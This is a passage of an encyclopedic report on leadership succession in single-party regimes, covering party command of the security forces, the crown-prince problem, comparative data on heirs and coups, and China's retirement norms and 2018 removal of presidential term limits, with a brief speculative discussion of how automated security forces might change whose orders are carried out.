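# Succession crises in single-party regimes with AI-controlled security forces

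## One-party rule, succession and control of force

In a single-party regime, one party holds power by law or in practice and fills the important posts. No competitive election settles who rules next. A succession crisis is a period after a leader dies, falls ill, retires or loses office when it is unclear who holds supreme power. Its outcome depends a good deal on the coercive forces, meaning the police, secret services, paramilitary units and army, so far as the rulers can use them inside the country. The best-known single-party regimes are communist. Communist parties still rule China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea, and one ruled the Soviet Union until 1991.

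States now run part of their surveillance and policing through software, which raises a new question for scholars of succession about whose commands the software would carry out during a leadership dispute. No ruling party has yet changed leaders while in command of fully automated forces, so any account of such a transfer is a projection from cases in which human officers had to choose whose orders to follow.

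### The party and its offices

All these states share a design that Ford Hart calls Leninist in *Soviet Lessons for China Watching*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. The term comes from Vladimir Lenin, whose Bolshevik party seized power in Russia in 1917. In a Leninist state, the ruling elite monopolizes power in the name of a revolutionary ideology, through a party that runs parallel to the state at every level, reaches inside it and dominates it. A Chinese province, for instance, has both a governor and a party secretary, and the party secretary is senior.

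The Chinese party's constitution, in the 2022 text that China Daily (2023) published in English, sets out a typical structure. A national congress meets every five years and elects a Central Committee, which must hold a full session, or plenum, at least once a year. The Central Committee elects the Political Bureau (Politburo), the smaller Standing Committee that leads it, and the general secretary, who must come from the Standing Committee. It also decides who sits on the Central Military Commission, the party body in charge of the army. Cuba's party has much the same structure but calls its top post first secretary.

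Authority formally flows up from the party congress, but in practice it mostly flows down from the leadership. Between plenums, the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers, and the general secretary convenes the meetings of both. Most of those who vote at a plenum owe their careers to the leaders they vote for. According to China Daily's *Communique of the first plenary session of the 20th CPC Central Committee* (2022), Xi Jinping presided over the one-day session in Beijing that re-elected him and chose the rest of the current leadership, with 203 full members and 168 alternates attending.

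Under the Chinese Communist Party's constitution, a vacant Central Committee seat goes to the alternate who received the most votes. Article 23, which covers the general secretary, contains no procedure for that person's death or incapacity. Only a plenum can elect a replacement, the Politburo convenes the plenum, and the general secretary convenes the Politburo. The surviving members could still meet, and presumably would, but politics rather than procedure would determine who called the meeting and whom that person excluded.

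A Leninist state also has separate top posts in the party, the state and the military, which one person may or may not combine. Xi is general secretary, state president and chairman of the military commission. Deng Xiaoping, who dominated Chinese politics in the 1980s, never held the party's top post, though he chaired the military commission for most of that decade. Cuba split the posts for a while. Miguel Díaz-Canel became head of state in 2018 but took over the party only in 2021. *Díaz-Canel* (2019), a July 2019 report in the official outlet Cubadebate, still identifies Raúl Castro as first secretary.

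Vietnam long preferred to divide power among "Four Pillars": the general secretary, the state president, the prime minister and the chair of the National Assembly. That arrangement weakened in April 2026, when General Secretary To Lam also became state president. Fatimah (2026), in *Vietnam elects Communist Party leader To Lam as president*, reported that all 495 deputies present endorsed the party's nomination. The vote illustrates how parliaments in this kind of system tend to ratify the ruling party's decisions. Fulcrum's *Vietnam’s Reconfigured Leadership*, an analysis from a Singapore research institute, presents the merger as unprecedented since the country's reunification. That is slightly overstated, since Nguyen Phu Trong held both posts from 2018 to 2021 after a president died in office. Trong's dual role did not last, and it is too early to know whether To Lam's will.

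### Who commands the police and the army

The Chinese army belongs to the party, not the government. The party claims "absolute leadership" over it in its program, and the chairperson of the Central Military Commission has overall responsibility for the commission's work. Another party organ, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, oversees the police and the courts. According to the Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, Xi has taken care to control that commission, along with the army, the intelligence and security ministries, and the party's discipline commission, which he has used to purge rivals.

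To Lam is now both General Secretary of Vietnam's ruling party and State President. Those offices also make him secretary of the party's Central Military Commission and chairman of the state's National Defense and Security Council, according to the government's announcement (VGP's *General Secretary To Lam unanimously elected as State President of Viet Nam* (2026)).

North Korea concentrates command the most. The *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense describes Kim Jong Un as holding full command because he is both Supreme Commander and chairman of the party's military commission. Several of the organs directly below him exist to watch the others. The General Political Bureau supervises the party's cells inside the army, the Military Security Bureau investigates crimes by soldiers, and the Guard Command protects the Kim family and is explicitly tasked with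 suppressing coups. A general who wanted to move against Kim would have to win over or evade all three.

These titles alone don't explain why anyone obeys. An officer who receives two conflicting orders will consider who can promote, transfer or arrest him next year, and in a Leninist state that is the party. Hart describes its control of appointments as extending beyond the party and the government to the army, the security services, the economy, the universities and the press. The system is known by the Russian word *nomenklatura*, the list of posts that the party reserves the right to fill. John P. Burns, writing about China in the 1980s, called it the critical feature of how the party manages its officials. In the Soviet Union, according to the New World Encyclopedia, one department of the central party kept records on members throughout the country, made the appointments at national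 level and approved those below. Its head was often a protégé of the general secretary. Stalin rose through this control over personnel, at a time when the general secretaryship seemed to be a clerical job.

Recent North Korean evidence supports the same conclusion, though some of it is weak. The better evidence is turnover. *Internal Security and IC Changes*, by North Korea Leadership Watch, counts six ministers of public security in roughly five years. Each commanded the police only for as long as Kim chose. Protocol order also fits, but it is a poor measure of power. According to Kwak (2026), in *North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress*, the party secretaries for organization and personnel ranked fourth and seventh on the platform at the February 2026 congress, while the defense minister ranked twelfth and the ministers for state security and the police ranked twenty-fifth and twenty-sixth.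 Kwak, a former South Korean intelligence officer, thinks that the man in third place had no real power left, and that Kim's influential sister ranked thirty-sixth only because of her formal title.

The power to appoint weakens at a succession because it works as a promise about the future, and the promise lapses when the leader who made it dies. Until officers know who will control the next promotions, the interest in promotion that kept them obedient gives them a reason to wait or to back a contender. This fits Hart's observation that in communist states born of their own revolutions, rather than installed by Moscow, the mortal danger has come from discord within the elite, not from popular revolt or foreign pressure. Officers are also part of that elite. By Fulcrum's count, the army holds 32 and the Ministry of Public Security 14 of the 180 full seats on Vietnam's 2026 Central Committee,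 so about a quarter of the votes for the next general secretary would come from the coercive forces.

### The stages of a succession

Myron Rush, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship goes through a cycle of stable rule, a succession crisis, and then either a resolution or the end of the political system. He added that the coming crisis affects the stable period too, because everybody anticipates it. Rush's cycle is too coarse to show who controls the police on a particular day, so this report uses six stages instead. Their names are working labels, not standard terms.

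1. *Designation*: the ruler or the party marks out a successor, or avoids doing so. Rulers have a reason to avoid it, the crown-prince problem, which is John Herz's name for the dilemma that an heir strong enough to inherit is strong enough to take over early. Sharman puts it as the heir having both the means and the motive to overthrow the ruler. Designation can also be half-made. South Korean intelligence now regards Kim Jong Un's daughter, Kim Ju Ae, as the designated successor, but Kwak points out that the 2026 congress gave the 13-year-old no title.
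2. *Incapacity*: the leader dies, becomes too ill to govern, or loses the ability to have orders carried out. At first very few people may know, most of them doctors, bodyguards and close aides.
3. *Interregnum*: the interval between the old leader's loss of control and the new leader's effective command. It may last hours or years. Selection and enforcement usually take place within it.
4. *Selection*: a party body or a clique settles on a name. The formal act is a plenum, like the one in Beijing in October 2022, but a handful of people have normally made the choice beforehand.
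5. *Enforcement*: the coercive forces make the choice stick. Guard units secure the leadership's offices and telephones, the police detain anyone who resists, and the army stays in its barracks or does not. Often there is nothing to see, because every contender has already guessed which way the forces would go.
6. *Consolidation*: the new leader gathers offices and fills posts with loyal people. To Lam became general secretary in August 2024 and state president, for the second time, in April 2026. By then, Fulcrum found, officials linked to his home province or to the public security ministry he used to run held a disproportionate share of the key provincial party posts.

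Real cases skip or repeat stages. A planned retirement, for example, skips the incapacity stage. Hua Guofeng, Mao Zedong's chosen successor, got through selection and enforcement in 1976 but failed at consolidation, losing control to Deng Xiaoping within a few years.

### Rules or persons

Successions differ most in how far they depend on the ruler. At one end of the scale is institutionalized succession, in which power passes by rules or settled norms (terms, retirement ages, votes of a party body) that bind the ruler too. At the other end is personalized succession, which depends on the ruler's own choice, family or network. All of these states hold party votes, so a vote alone is little evidence that a succession is institutionalized. The test is whether the rule would hold if the ruler wanted something else.

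Vietnam is nearest the institutionalized end, because its party congresses have repeatedly replaced leaders and several offices have shared power, although Fulcrum now describes a "thinner collective leadership" whose safeguards are harder to use. The late Soviet Union falls somewhere in the middle. The Politburo chose each new general secretary and the Central Committee confirmed the choice, but no term limit or retirement age required the old one to leave, and Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office. China moved toward the institutionalized end after Mao but has moved back under Xi, who is in his third term as general secretary with no one publicly positioned to succeed him. Cuba mixes the two, since Fidel Castro gave way to his brother Raúl, who then retired in favor of a party official he had promoted from outside the family. North Korea is at the personalized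 end, with three generations of one family in power.

These are judgments about tendencies, and a country's position can change within one leader's time in office. This happened in China, where norms that had looked settled for two decades lasted only as long as the top leader accepted them.

### Three degrees of automation

The phrase "AI-controlled security forces" covers very different things, and for a succession the differences matter more than how clever the software is.

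At the lowest degree, software advises officers. It matches a face to a name, ranks informers' tips, or flags a phone that was at a protest, and an officer decides what to do. At the middle degree, software directs officers. It picks the target, sends a patrol to the address and orders a checkpoint closed, and they carry out its instructions. At the highest degree, machines act on command without officers, as an armed drone would if it could find and attack a person without anyone approving the strike.

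Today's states are mostly at the first two degrees. There are narrow exceptions, such as a gate that refuses a flagged identity card without a guard, but a person still makes the arrest and, in nearly all domestic policing, fires the gun. Much of the talk about the most closed states is guesswork. For example, North Korea Leadership Watch suggests that the country's renamed secret police might come to rely more on electronic surveillance with AI analysis, which would be advisory software.

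Each step up the scale leaves fewer people who can stop an order by refusing it. Officers who only take advice from software can ignore it, though whoever runs the software decides what they know about the rival they have been told to detain. Officers whom software directs can still refuse, but each sees only a small task, such as one address on a list, and may not realize that the list includes half the Politburo. When machines act without officers, nobody at the scene can refuse. The decision then rests with whoever can issue a valid command or change the software, and with the machine's principal, meaning the person, office or body whose orders it is built to obey.

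Automating the security forces would alter the party's oldest method of control, its power over appointments. That power works on people because they have careers to lose, but promotions and purges have no effect on drones. In a fully automated force, the party would have to apply its hold over personnel to the engineers, administrators and commanders with access to the system. There would be far fewer of them than there are officers in a police force or an army, so a contender would have far fewer people to win over during an interregnum.

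## Why naming a successor endangers a ruler

A ruler can shorten or avoid an interregnum by choosing a successor in advance, but most do not. In *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, San Diego, Lee (2026) found that formal successors were in place for only about 21 percent of the years of authoritarian rule between 1966 and 2023. The usual explanation is the crown-prince problem, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1952. A known heir would make the people around a ruler safer, but might not make the ruler safer.

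### The elites and the heir

Without an heir, the danger comes from the ministers, generals and party bosses whose support keeps the ruler in office. The ruler's promises to them lapse at death, so if nobody knows who is next, each has to prepare for a fight, knowing that the winner will probably get rid of the losers. One of them may therefore benefit from acting while the ruler is still alive, because the others will rally around whoever carries out a successful coup. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem.

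Naming an heir gives everyone the same person to rally around, but it also creates a rival, because the heir rules for longer if the ruler leaves power sooner. Waiting is also risky for the heir, who may die first or fall from favor, as several men once expected to lead China did. The position brings offices, money and allies, so the heir's ability to mount a coup grows with time.

A ruler can respond by replacing heirs before any of them becomes strong, but Sharman points out that an heir who expects to be replaced has more reason to move against the ruler quickly. *Designated Succession*, by Li, Yu and Zhang, finds in a theoretical model that rulers appoint successors only when they can remove them. But elites can't rely on an heir who is easy to remove, which brings back the coordination problem.

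### Tullock's patient son

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1987 that the right choice of heir could ease both dangers. A son is usually a generation younger than his father and can expect many years in power even if his father dies naturally, so in Tullock's words, "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die." A brother or a senior general is closer to the ruler's age and has less time to wait. A young heir also offers the elites a longer future in which to collect their rewards. And a son is a focal point, an obvious candidate people can agree on without negotiating.

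Other relatives have proved dangerous. Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983. In Equatorial Guinea in 1979, Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle, Francisco Macías Nguema. Obiang's case does not fit easily with Tullock's reasoning, because he was eighteen years younger than his uncle and still did not wait for power.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested the idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states elected their kings, so there was often no clear heir. In others, the crown went to the ruler's eldest brother (agnatic seniority), and in the rest it went to the eldest son (primogeniture).

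| Succession rule | Monarchs | Overthrown by domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Using a Cox model, which estimates the risk of overthrow at each point in a reign, Kokkonen and Sundell estimated that this risk was 75 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. Their count of overthrown monarchs includes those who died in civil wars or were murdered by domestic actors.

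But perhaps only kings who already controlled their nobles could impose primogeniture. To address this, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared each state only with itself at other times, holding constant its religion, whether it had a parliament and whether the previous monarch had lost the throne. The risk was still 66 percent lower under primogeniture. This method removes permanent differences between states such as France and Poland, but a king could still have changed the law just after gaining control of his nobles, so some of the effect may be due to that control.

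In the same comparison, the risk under agnatic seniority was 2.6 times the risk under election. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is better off with no clear heir than with one of similar age. They also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne as monarchs succeeded by sons. That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because losing the throne affects who succeeds, and a usurper seldom hands the crown to the deposed king's son.

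Most modern dictators are not monarchs, and few pass power to their children. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, collected data on 258 rulers since the Second World War who were not monarchs and held power for at least three years, and identified 22 cases in which a son might have inherited. He argued that the outcome depended on whether the party was older than the ruler. A party that has already chosen a leader gives elites a way to agree on another. Where the ruler came first, elites have no experience of choosing a leader through the party and may prefer a son to an open fight.

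Most of the cases follow that pattern. Where the ruler preceded the party, five of seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. Where the party came first, sons succeeded in only three of fifteen cases. Whether the ruler or the party came first therefore accounts for 17 of the 22 outcomes. Brownlee's sample is small, though, and it leaves out rulers who fell before the question arose, among them Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, whose son had been the front-runner to inherit a communist state. Brownlee also noted that if Raúl Castro succeeded Fidel, it would be the only case in his data of a long-serving ruler passing over several eligible sons for a brother.

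### The people passed over

In Herz's dilemma, a ruler must fear both the heir and the elites as a group. Sharman adds the particular members of the elite who hoped to be chosen. Once the ruler names someone else, a coup may be their only remaining route to the top. They have a reason to act quickly, before the heir gathers enough offices and allies to be hard to remove.

For years, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe kept two possible successors in competition and gave the vice presidency to the one he trusted less. In 2017 he ended the ambiguity by dismissing his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who replaced Mugabe soon afterward.

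Mexico's ruling party managed the same danger better. Between 1934 and 2000 it carried out eleven peaceful transfers, one every six years, in which the outgoing president chose his successor from the cabinet. Presidents pretended that three or four ministers were still in the running and told the party their choice as late as they could, so that the party lined up behind the winner before the losers could organize. Presidents also left office on a known date, an advantage Sharman does not stress, so the heir had little to gain by moving early.

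The elites around a ruler are right to worry about an heir, even one who means the ruler no harm. Goldring and Ward (2025) argue in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond* that personalist rulers help the heir build a power base outside their own inner circle. Once in office, the new leader relies on that base while pushing the old inner circle aside, and later turns on members of the base as well. Kim Jong Un had his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, executed two years after inheriting power. An adviser who foresees such treatment has a motive to stop the succession while the old ruler is still alive.

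Some theorists instead expect an heir to protect the ruler. Kai Konrad and Vai-Lam Mui modeled a contest between a king, a prince and a duke, in which a duke who wants the throne must defeat both the king and the prince. The prince stands to inherit, so he has a reason to fight for the king. Konrad and Mui call this the barrier effect. Lee objects that the prince in their model can never join forces with the duke. In Lee's own model, the heir can use the new position against the ruler, so naming one helps the ruler only in a narrow range of circumstances.

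Lee does find one subtler benefit to naming an heir. Plotters who can't tell whether the heir is loyal may take the appointment as a sign that the ruler trusts the heir, and so not dare to approach. A disloyal heir would then find no partners and would have to wait. This works only as long as the elites believe that the ruler is a good judge of loyalty.

### The trade-off in numbers

The following calculation is only an illustration. Its starting point is roughly realistic, since successful coups occurred in 4 percent of the country-years in Sharman's sample of autocracies, but the other numbers are invented.

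Suppose that elites overthrow a ruler who has no heir with a probability of 4 percent a year. The chance of lasting ten years is then 0.96^10, or 66 percent. Now suppose that naming an heir halves the danger from the elites, to 2 percent, but adds a yearly probability *s* that the heir seizes power. The chance of lasting ten years becomes:

(1 − 0.02 − *s*)^10

If *s* is 1 percent, this is 0.97^10, or 74 percent, and the ruler gains by naming an heir. If *s* is 4 percent, it is 0.94^10, or 54 percent, and the ruler would have been safer without one. The break-even point is an *s* of 2 percent, where the heir adds exactly as much danger as the appointment removes. (Adding the two risks together ignores the chance that both coups happen in the same year, which is tiny at this scale.)

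The risk from rivals who are passed over can be added in the same way. If the heir contributes 1 percent and these rivals another 1 percent, the total returns to 4 percent and naming an heir no longer reduces the ruler's risk. Tullock in effect argues that *s* is small for a son, but Kokkonen and Sundell's results for brothers suggest that it can easily exceed the break-even point.

A constant *s* is unrealistic, though, because heirs grow stronger. If *s* instead starts at 0.5 percent in the first year and rises by half a point each year, the ruler's yearly risk is lower with an heir for the first three years and equal in the fourth. Because of that early advantage, the chance of having survived stays higher with an heir until about the seventh year, when it is 75 percent either way. After ten years it is 61 percent with an heir and 66 percent without. On these numbers, an old ruler who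 expects to live another five years should name an heir and a ruler of fifty should not, so delay is not necessarily a sign of vanity or denial.

### Do succession rules prevent coups?

Kokkonen and Sundell studied kings, and several political scientists have looked for the same effect in modern dictatorships. In *Countering Coups*, Frantz and Stein (2017) found that dictators with institutionalized succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that these rules give ambitious members of the elite more reason to wait than to plot, which makes it harder for plotters to find partners. According to Lee, they also reason that anyone who betrays a plot can hope to move up the line of succession.

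Meng (2021) found in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that African autocracies whose constitutions formally designated the vice president as successor were more likely to transfer power peacefully. She thinks this is because the office comes with its own resources, which deter other factions from challenging the succession. This mainly benefits the regime rather than the ruler, because the resources that help a vice president take over after the ruler's death would also help in a coup.

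Causation could run the other way in all such findings. Secure rulers may be the ones who can safely adopt succession rules, which would make the rules look protective even if they did nothing. Frantz and Stein tried to deal with this by using instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on the variation in rules explained by some outside factor. It works if that factor affects coups only through the rules, which is hard to prove.

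Sharman instead asked what leads a regime to have a designated successor. He trained a machine-learning model on 23 features of each country, such as its wealth and the age of its leader, to estimate the probability of a successful coup in each of 2,400 country-years between 1961 and 2006. He then compared each country with itself over time. When the risk of a coup rose by 10 percentage points, the probability of having a vice president fell by 3.8 to 5.5 points, a sizable drop given that only a fifth of the observations had one. This suggests that rulers adopt successors when they already feel safe, and that earlier studies may have been wrong to treat successors as a cause of that security.

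Some of the link between high risk and missing vice presidents probably arises because coups overturn constitutions and are often followed by more coups. In El Salvador, one of Sharman's own examples, the estimated risk peaked at about 45 percent in 1980, while the vice presidency was vacant. The vacancy was not a ruler's decision to avoid having an heir, since a junta had seized power in October 1979 and suspended the office.

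In her earlier book, *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), which covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010, Meng found that weak leaders who adopted rules limiting their own power faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak leaders who did not. This comparison is more informative than one between all rulers with rules and all rulers without them, because both groups started out weak. Sharman could be right about who usually adopts rules while Meng is right that they help. Rules probably do protect rulers, but less than the raw correlations suggest.

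### When the ruler dies in office

*When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examines what happened to the regimes of all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. According to their summary on the site Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), the regime was still intact a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. A coup occurred in the year of the death in only 6 percent of cases.

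An earlier op-ed by the same two scholars, which Madan reposted as *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, gives a different survival figure, 92 percent, for a period ending in 2014. Sharman's *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance* (2024) cites the study for a 25 percent chance of collapse with no time limit, which is close to the study's five-year figure.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz compare natural deaths in office with every other way in which autocrats leave power, after which only 43 percent of regimes lasted a year. The comparison exaggerates the calming effect of a natural death, since the other exits include coups and revolts, many of which aim to bring the regime down. Rulers who died in office had also usually been good at keeping elites loyal, and had held power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest. Their supporters had already shown that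 they preferred the existing arrangement, and most continued to prefer it.

Highly personalized dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, collapsed within a year of the leader's death in 22 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for institutionalized ones. Only about ten regimes in the whole sample fell that quickly, so these percentages are uncertain. The difference fits Brownlee's finding that an established party gives elites a way to choose a successor.

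### Single-party regimes in these samples

The 6 percent is a poor estimate for China or Vietnam, because the pooled studies fit such states badly. The Loop's *Dictators beware!*, an article on a political science site, reports that ruling parties existed in about 73 percent of country-years of autocracy between 1946 and 2010. A category that broad includes both the Chinese Communist Party and parties that do little more than run a president's election campaigns. This may be why a 2017 seminar paper by Meng, *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession. Having a party that controls every important appointment might still predict one.

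Measures of whether a ruler has a designated successor work poorly in Leninist states. China's state constitution provides for the vice president to replace a president who dies, but the post that matters is general secretary, not president. Sharman treats a country led by a general secretary as having no vice president, because that leader's power comes from outside the constitution. His results are therefore little help in predicting when a general secretary will name an heir.

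Coups may also look like party votes. In October 1964 Leonid Brezhnev, by then in effect the second man in the Soviet party, helped remove Nikita Khrushchev and took his place. The plotters had the head of the KGB on their side, and the Central Committee approved the change at a plenum. This was an almost pure case of the crown-prince problem, but no troops fought in the streets, and a researcher could reasonably record it as either a coup or a party vote.

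Finally, a regime can survive a succession crisis. The Soviet regime was intact a year after Stalin died in March 1953, so it came through well by the standard of *When Dictators Die*. But within that year his heirs had arrested and shot Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the police and secret services.

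## China's retirement rules and the end of presidential term limits

Mexico's ruling party kept its transfers of power peaceful partly because everyone knew when the president would leave. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, China's Communist Party spent about two decades building a similarly predictable system. It passed its top post from one living leader to another on schedule in 2002 and 2012, and many scholars concluded that it had solved the succession problem. In 2018 Xi Jinping had parliament delete the only written limit on how long he could hold any of his three main posts.

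### How succession by rule came together

In August 1980 Deng Xiaoping warned the Politburo against the "over-concentration of power" that had built up under Mao. Two years later, a new state constitution limited the president and vice president to two consecutive five-year terms. The presidency is largely ceremonial, though. According to *Only Socialism Can Save China*, an analysis of the 2018 session of parliament, a president's real power comes from also serving as general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission. Neither post has ever had a term limit.

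Below the general secretary, the party came to rely on age to decide who retires. Under the convention known as "seven up, eight down", a leader who is 67 when a party congress meets may serve another five years, and one who is 68 must retire. Ling Li (2022) notes in *The Hidden Significance and Resilience of the Age-Limit Norm* that no party charter, directive or regulation contains this rule. In 2016 Deng Maosheng, a party policy official, dismissed it as "folklore" when reporters asked about it (The Japan Times, 2016).

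Li tested the convention by comparing the ages of the leaders who left, stayed or rose at each congress from 1997 to 2022. Apart from the general secretary, every member of the Politburo Standing Committee who had reached the age limit, which was 70 in 1997 and 68 from 2002, retired. Until 2022, every member below the limit also kept a seat, so the most senior leaders were almost guaranteed tenure until a known date. Ordinary Politburo members had less protection, because the party could drop them before they reached 68. Among the general secretaries, Jiang Zemin retired at 76 and Hu Jintao at 69, and Xi began a third term at 69.

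The party also began to choose leaders far in advance. In 1992 Deng had Hu, then 49, promoted to the Standing Committee as the eventual successor to Jiang, who had been general secretary for only three years. Hu became vice president in 1998 and a vice chairman of the military commission in 1999. *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited*, a 2019 exchange of essays between Fewsmith and Nathan, shows them disagreeing about much of this history. In Fewsmith's account, Deng wanted each generation of leaders to choose its successors' successors rather than its own, so that nobody could prolong his influence by picking his own heir. The arrangement also eased the crown-prince problem. Hu knew when he was due to take over, and Jiang could not easily replace him, so Hu had little reason to try to take power early.

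Finally, the leader handed over his posts in stages. The Central Committee fills the party posts, usually at a congress in the autumn, and the National People's Congress, China's parliament, fills the state posts the following March. The military chair is two posts, because the party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, normally with the same members. Deng had set a precedent for giving up the military posts last. He gave up his other positions in 1987 but chaired the party's commission until November 1989 and the state's until March 1990.

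| Post | Jiang to Hu | Hu to Xi |
|---|---|---|
| General secretary | November 2002 | November 2012 |
| State president | March 2003 | March 2013 |
| Chairman, party military commission | September 2004 | November 2012 |
| Chairman, state military commission | March 2005 | March 2013 |

### Jiang Zemin keeps the army

At the November 2002 congress, Jiang left the Central Committee but remained chairman of the military commission, which governs the party's army. Hu, the new general secretary, was only a vice chairman of the commission, so he ranked below Jiang there even though Jiang held no other party office. Jiang had also secured a majority on the Standing Committee, which grew from seven members to nine, six of them his allies by Fewsmith's count.

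The generals publicly backed Jiang, who could promote them. *The PLA and the 16th Party Congress* (Mulvenon, 2003) found that the heads of the army's four general departments each publicly promised to heed the party leadership "and Chairman Jiang". The army's newspaper pledged "absolute" loyalty to Jiang by name and mentioned Hu only as the core of the new Central Committee.

Some officers disliked the arrangement. At the March 2003 session of parliament, two army delegates complained that one center means loyalty and two centers mean trouble. The remark is a pun. In written Chinese, "center" above "heart" makes "loyalty," and two centers above "heart" make "trouble." The army's own newspaper printed it. Mulvenon, in *Reduced Budgets, the “Two Centers,” and Other Mysteries*, took it as an attack on Jiang's decision to stay and as evidence of real dissent in the ranks. That reading is plausible,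 but it rests on one cryptic article.

Jiang resigned from the party's commission in September 2004. Mulvenon, in *The King Is Dead! Long Live the King!*, points out that the opening of his resignation letter reused the wording of Deng's 1989 letter. Jiang explained that he had stayed on because of a complicated international situation and the demands of building up the army. Neither had become less pressing by 2004, so they do not explain the timing of his departure. Mulvenon suggests that Jiang may have been copying Deng's two-year delay, or that his colleagues may have pushed him out because the split with Hu was complicating policy.

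Lyman Miller, in *With Hu in Charge, Jiang's at Ease*, thinks that Jiang probably planned the date he would step down, perhaps as early as 2002. Miller shows that press reports of a fierce struggle contradicted one another and misread routine events. He also wrote, fairly for 2005, that no other leader of a major communist country had ever stepped down by plan and handed power to a younger person chosen in advance, so the standard for comparison was low.

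For six months after the resignation, China had two military chairmen. Hu chaired the party's commission, while Jiang still chaired the state's and continued to sign regulations for the army. Miller, reading the two constitutions together with the 1997 defense law, found that the state commission technically commanded the troops. But decisions about war belonged to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and Jiang no longer sat on either. If the leadership had needed to use force that winter, it would have been unclear who was in command. Human officers could tolerate the ambiguity because everybody involved knew that parliament would settle the matter in March. An automated system built to obey "the chairman of the Central Military Commission" would have needed a rule for choosing between the two men.

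### The clean transfer of 2012

Miller expected Hu to follow the pattern and keep the military chair until 2014 or 2015. Instead, Hu handed over both the party leadership and the party's military commission in November 2012, and Xi took over the state posts in March 2013. Nathan describes this as the first time a Chinese leader passed on control of the party, the state and the military all on schedule.

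Hu's handover to Xi, the cleanest transfer, may have owed more to Hu's weakness than to respect for rules. In Fewsmith's account, Jiang had filled the top of the army with his own appointees, and Hu never gained real command of it. From 2007, Jiang loyalists also headed the party's discipline commission, the police ministry and the commission overseeing the police and courts. A leader that weak could hardly have stayed on as military chairman if others objected. Hu may also have wanted to spare Xi the two centers of power he had faced himself, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

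Not everyone accepted the choice of heir, either. Fewsmith thinks that Bo Xilai, whom the party passed over for Xi in 2007, plotted with senior security and military figures to overturn that choice. Nathan thinks Bo merely campaigned too openly.

### The amendment of March 2018

The amendment that drew the world's attention deleted a clause from Article 79 of the state constitution. Its third paragraph had set the president's and vice president's terms at five years, the same length as parliament's, and added that they "must not serve more than two consecutive terms". The amendment removed only this limit. NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) sets out the old and new versions side by side.

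The party followed the legal procedure throughout. The Central Committee approved the party's proposals in January 2018, and parliament's Standing Committee (not the Politburo's) held a special two-day session at the end of that month to turn them into a draft, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC to Convene Special Session to Consider Draft Constitutional Amendment* (2018). The public learned of the change to Article 79 only on February 25, when the state news agency announced it. Parliament voted two weeks later, on March 11.

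| Vote on the amendment | Deputies |
|---|---|
| In favor | 2,958 |
| Against | 2 |
| Abstained | 3 |
| Invalid ballot | 1 |
| Absent | 16 |

Amending the constitution requires the support of two-thirds of all deputies, or 1,987 of 2,980. Deputies voted on all 21 articles as a single package, so they could not vote separately on ending term limits. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that censors had rushed to remove an unusual amount of online criticism.

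Before the vote, parliament's spokesman, Zhang Yesui, gave one of the three official justifications for removing the presidential term limit. He said it would bring the presidency into line with the posts of general secretary and military chairman (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). The party could also have aligned the three posts by limiting the other two.

The party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, argued that the amendment did not mean life tenure because the party constitution forbids it, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese paper says reform does not mean lifelong presidency* (2018). The constitution does bar lifelong tenure for officials, but it sets no term limit or retirement age.

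After the vote, Shen Chunyao, a senior legislative official, defended the change as a way to uphold unified leadership under Xi. Beijing Review's *Constitutional Amendment Good for China's Enduring Peace, Stability* (2018) presented his case as a defense of "three in one" leadership, in which one person holds all three posts. Jiang had praised the same doctrine in 2004 when he handed the military chair to Hu, but in 2018 the party used it to justify letting one person keep all three posts.

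Since the presidency carries little power, Xi could have left it in 2023 and stayed on as general secretary and military chairman. Nathan suggests that Xi rejected this option because he would have needed a stand-in president, as Vladimir Putin did when Dmitry Medvedev served as Russia's president from 2008 to 2012. The stand-in would have represented China at summits between heads of state and formally headed a state apparatus that Xi was strengthening to carry out his own policies.

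The term limit mattered more for setting a date for the succession than for restricting the presidency. One person normally held the presidency, the party leadership and the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission, so officials expected Xi Jinping, who would have had to leave the presidency in March 2023, to retire as general secretary at the party congress in autumn 2022. Ambitious officials could plan around that date, but once the limit was removed, they no longer knew when the next transfer of power would come, and preparing for it too early risked looking disloyal.

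Parliament kept the premier's two-term limit when it removed the president's. The same package of amendments created a State Supervision Commission to investigate officials and limited its chairperson to two consecutive terms.

### The dispute over institutionalization

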